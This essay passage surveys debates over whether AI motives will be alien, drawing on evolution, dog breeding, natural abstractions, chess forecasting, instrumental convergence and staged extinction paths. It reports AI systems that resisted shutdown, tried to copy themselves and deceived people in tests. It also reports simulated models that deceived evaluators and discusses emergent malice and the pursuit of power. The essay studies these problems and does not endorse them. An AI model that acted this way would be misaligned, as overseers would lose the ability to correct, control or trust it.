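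Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent differs from natural selection, and argue in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* that the difference makes human-like values less likely. The human genome's roughly 3 billion bases, at two bits each, fit into 750 megabytes, so selection had to use simple solutions. The simpler way to make someone look like a good friend is with genes that make them a real one, rather than genes that specify when to pretend. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than a thousand times as much as the genome. Gradient descent can use that space to store an enormous number of separate patterns of friendly conversation, without needing to make the model friendly.

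Pope doubts that gradient descent favours simple solutions any less than evolution does. Emergent misalignment gives him some support, because it suggests that training on insecure code altered a general trait and not just coding habits. That trait was malice, though, which makes the evidence awkward for an optimist like Pope.

An answer in the discussion *Natural selection vs gradient descent* defends a weaker use of the analogy, in which evolution shows only that a system trained on a reward need not adopt that reward as its goal, or even know what it is. Other examples would work as well, such as the imagined agent that learned to seek red objects when its designers wanted it to reach doors. Contraception shows that such a mismatch is possible, but not how often one will occur in AI systems or how large it will be.

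Researchers also disagree about how suddenly general abilities might appear. Human civilization developed in a tiny fraction of the time evolution took to produce the human brain, and some writers expect AI systems to make a similar jump, called a sharp left turn. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope replies that the human jump had causes specific to evolution. For most of the history of life, what an animal learned was mostly lost when it died, until humans began passing on large amounts of knowledge through teaching and language. A network keeps what it learns in its weights throughout training, so there is no similar bottleneck to remove. If he is right, developers are more likely to see intermediate systems they can learn from before the first general ones arrive.

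### Dogs as a better comparison

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to the 2025 book, compares AI training to dog breeding. Developers choose the training text and the rewards, as breeders choose which animals reproduce. Dogs have lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and many breeds rarely attack people unprompted. Gradient descent should be more precise than breeding, because it adjusts every weight in response to examples without waiting for a useful mutation.

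The essay doesn't claim that this makes AI safe. Superintelligent dogs might still replace humanity with ideal owners who loved and played with them more than people do. Breeders also began with wolves, which were already social mammals with fairly well-known habits, while a neural network begins with random weights.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, use domestication to answer a different argument, from Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Hendrycks observes that natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals vary, some variants leave more copies than others, and offspring resemble their parents. He expects competing AI systems to meet these conditions and therefore become selfish. Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets all three, yet it has often produced meek and obedient animals. The result depends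 on whether selection is blind or controlled by someone with foresight.

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich consider current AI systems domesticated by that test, since people decide which models to develop, copy and release. They warn that domesticated systems can still be dangerous. An army could breed AI systems for lethality, as people have bred some dogs for aggression. If AI systems began copying themselves without supervision, they would be feral, and blind selection for selfishness could begin.

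An intelligent system might hide its selfishness from the people selecting it, but Boudry and Friederich reply that this objection assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. Ofria's self-replicating programs show that concealment, at least, can evolve without a selfish motive. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026), most simulated populations likewise ended up with deceptive models that scored highly on tests but had little real value. Combining better evaluators with tests that adapted to the models prevented this without greatly reducing performance, but no single remedy did.

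Domestication also requires people to treat good and bad systems differently. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which serving humans reduces an AI system's ability to replicate. If humans reward all systems equally, selection never favours the helpful ones. As a simplified example, suppose helpfulness reduces a system's copies by 5% and human support adds 10%. If all systems get support, helpful ones make 1.05 copies for every 1.10 that the others make. If only helpful systems get support, they make 1.05 copies for every 1.00 that the others make. People can support helpful systems selectively only if they can tell which ones are helpful, and in the simulation, the deceptive models were the ones that passed the tests.

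Boudry and Friederich set aside the possibility that an AI might seek power as a means to some other goal. Their argument is therefore a good answer to Hendrycks, but it doesn't address much of Yudkowsky and Soares's case, which doesn't require AI systems to evolve a selfish nature.

### Does human text make a mind human?

Unlike natural selection and Thompson's evolutionary algorithm, language models learn from human writing. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues that this makes the first premise of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, that AI motives will be alien, less certain than they suggest. A model has to understand words such as "helpfulness" and "harmlessness" early in its development. Understanding a concept doesn't guarantee caring about it, but it makes later training more likely to build the model's motives out of that concept.

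He adds that people who worry about alignment sometimes count only the evidence that supports their worry. If a chatbot's strange behaviour in a new situation is evidence that alignment is hard, sensible behaviour in such a situation should be evidence that it is easier.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a person can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk. They compare a language model to someone shut in a box with trillions of examples of alien conversation. That person learns to continue the conversations without becoming anything like the aliens. They also suspected, in what they call a wild guess, that the models of 2024 differed from people by relying on a vast number of fairly shallow patterns. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 126 layers that each do about four operations in sequence, so it can take only about 500 steps in a row before producing a token. However, a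 model can take more steps by writing out its reasoning, and by August 2025 they thought newer models seemed less shallow.

The addition experiment with Claude supports their distinction between describing a process and using it. Carlsmith's view is supported by the persona account, in which later training mostly selects a character that the model learned from human text. The two are compatible, since a model could have a recognizably human character but calculate in an inhuman way. To predict whether the model will lie, an observer may need to know only about its character.

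Later training for reward makes the human part a less reliable guide, especially on tasks with little human behaviour to imitate. If the first general AI systems are trained on human text and then only briefly for reward, their motives will probably be easier to understand than if the reward training is very long. Even then, people could predict these systems wrongly by using themselves as a model, as they did when they predicted GPT-4o's choices.

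### Shared concepts

Capable systems might also resemble people because both have to deal with the same world. The alignment researcher John Wentworth developed the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that the world has a limited number of useful summaries and that many kinds of mind will discover them. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but predicting how hard it will press on its container takes only a few numbers, such as its temperature. Almost every other detail makes no difference at a distance. A mind that tracked temperature could make good predictions with little computation, whether it evolved or was trained. If trees, people and promises are natural summaries too, then an AI may think about the world in terms that people recognize.

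Pope makes a similar argument against Yudkowsky's map of possible minds. Even if the map is enormous, the minds that anyone can build could occupy very little of it, because only some learning methods work well and developers train most powerful systems on similar collections of human text. He notes that the human brain and modern AI systems both learn mainly by predicting their surroundings and less from reward, although most developers weren't trying to copy the brain.

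The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that as networks become more capable, they converge on the same representation of reality, even if some learn from text and others from images. One test uses photographs with captions. For a given photograph, researchers list the other photographs that a vision model represents most similarly. They then list the captions that a language model represents as most similar to that photograph's caption. The score is the fraction of the listed photographs whose captions are also listed. Huh and colleagues found that better language models matched vision models more closely, but the scores reached only about 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference between the representations.

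Evidence from the earlier cases is also mixed. All the main modular addition networks represented numbers as circles, and the grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's ideas. But subliminal learning usually failed between model families, which suggests that models with similar abilities can have quite different internal arrangements. KataGo is a particularly clear exception, because it became superhuman at Go without properly learning when a ring of stones is safe.

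Agreement among today's networks is also weaker evidence than it appears, because developers train many of them on overlapping data. Carlsmith points out that researchers also more easily notice the features inside a network that make sense to them. Even if two systems had exactly the same concepts, they could still have opposite goals.

### Predicting the result and not the moves

The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge argued that authors can't realistically write characters much more intelligent than themselves, because they would have to think of everything the characters would. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to chess. Anyone who could always predict a grandmaster's next move could play as well as the grandmaster by making the predicted moves. A weaker player can still predict who will win.

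Chess ratings make that prediction precise. If a player's rating is *d* points higher than the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0.

| Rating lead | Expected score per game |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

A player with a 400-point rating lead should score about 91 points in 100 games. If a spectator has a 50% chance of guessing each of the stronger player's moves, the chance of guessing 40 in a row is 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. The spectator therefore has a very good idea of the result despite knowing almost nothing about how the game will go. A larger lead makes the result easier to predict and the moves harder for a weak player to guess.

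This answers a common complaint about the argument for AI risk, that nobody can call AI unpredictable and also predict a disaster. The two claims don't conflict if they are about different things. But the chess forecast depends on conditions that may not hold for a general AI system. Players get their ratings from many games against similar opponents. KataGo's record did not reveal its weakness to rings, which its usual opponents never tried. A new AI system in conflict with human institutions would have no comparable record. The spectator also knows that both players want checkmate. If we don't know an AI's goals, we can infer from its skill only that it will probably achieve them.

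### Goals that many other goals require

Instrumental convergence is an attempt to predict some of such a system's behavior without knowing its final goal. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that staying in operation, gaining resources and acquiring power are useful for almost any purpose, so systems with very different goals should tend to pursue them. A system whose only goal is to prove theorems can prove more of them if it has more computers and isn't switched off, so the argument applies to it even if it doesn't fear death or enjoy power.

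A simple count shows why the argument is attractive. Suppose an agent can either let itself be switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the one it prefers, staying on is better for nine goals out of ten. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved similar but more general results in 2021.

Critics object to the assumption about goals because developers don't choose an AI's goals at random. If training made 95% of systems prefer to be switched off on request, the number of other possible outcomes wouldn't matter. Pope questions whether trained systems must have goals of the required kind at all. He compares a language model to water, which reliably flows downhill but doesn't dig a deeper lake bed so that it can flow further. Likewise, he says, a language model predicts text without wanting to. His argument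 is harder to defend for agents trained to complete long tasks, since they do look for ways around obstacles.

When agents compete, pursuing individual power to the extreme can also reduce an agent's fitness. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* contrasts instrumental convergence with what it calls fitness convergence, in which the presence of many agents affects which behaviour survives. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) hold that more resources or freedom of action may help a system complete a task, depending on the system and its constraints, but that this doesn't mean every capable AI must seek power.

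Some evidence supports the conditional version. Carlsmith notes that AI systems in tests have deceived people, tried to copy themselves elsewhere and resisted being shut down. Most did so for reasons people could understand, such as completing a task, although some may have valued power or survival for their own sake. He had not seen an especially worrying case in which a system did these things for a truly strange goal. The tests therefore support the prediction about means more than the claim that AI goals will be alien.

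### From surprise to danger

A surprising strategy may do no harm. Move 37 won a board game, and Krenn's program gave physicists a new method. Predictable systems can also be dangerous, such as a weapon that always hits its target. An argument that people will not foresee what a system does therefore needs further steps to show that the system will do something terrible.

Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, that current AI systems have strange motives. He also accepts that an AI that pursued slightly wrong long-term goals with extreme power would leave a world with almost nothing of value to people. But he argues that developers don't need to build such an AI. They could instead aim for one that follows instructions and refuses to deceive people or seize power, whatever its other motives. An image classifier can misclassify pictures that no person would get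 wrong and still be reliable enough to use. Similarly, an AI's reasons for refusing to go rogue could be quite unlike a person's, as long as it refused whenever it had the opportunity.

"Every situation" is a demanding requirement. Yudkowsky and Soares expect attempts to build such an AI to fail, because they think keeping power would be useful to it whatever it wanted. Carlsmith agrees that strange motives make it harder to predict how a system will apply a rule in a new case, and that a system might find a harmful plan that its rules don't quite forbid. He thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives in AI systems more intelligent than people, but he is less pessimistic about it than Yudkowsky and Soares.

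Sims and the tokamak team both had time to correct unexpected behavior before it did any harm. If a system's first serious surprise caused irreversible harm, explaining it afterwards would be of little use.

Sienicki and Sienicki separate the path to human extinction into stages. A hazardous process has to affect the real world, spread widely and defeat attempts to stop it. It must then become a catastrophe for civilization, and efforts at protection or recovery must fail before the loss is permanent. None of this requires an AI that hates people. Evidence for one stage doesn't prove the others, and surprising behaviour in a game or a laboratory is evidence about the beginning of the sequence. Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate probabilities, but if there were six transitions and each had a 90% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have a 53% chance of happening.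 At 50% each, the chance would be 1.6%. There may also be several routes to the same result, so blocking one of them would not remove the danger.

### How to forecast an AI system's behaviour

These disagreements lead to different advice. Yudkowsky and Soares would predict the outcome a capable system will bring about without trying to predict the steps, and would not assume that good behaviour will continue when the system gains new options. Since they don't think anyone knows how to make that outcome good, they want governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI. Pope would begin with the training data and ask which actions earned reward, without relying on arguments from evolution. Boudry and Friederich would watch who decides which systems get copied, and would treat unsupervised copying as the main warning sign.

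Carlsmith would put more weight on how systems behave in realistic new situations, including both good and bad results. He hopes that early systems that follow instructions about as reliably as current ones could help with alignment research, and he wants developers to stop depending on strange motives as quickly as possible. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* similarly says that no analogy can replace experiments on the systems themselves. It mentions emergent misalignment as a result that no one would have expected from comparisons with dogs or people.
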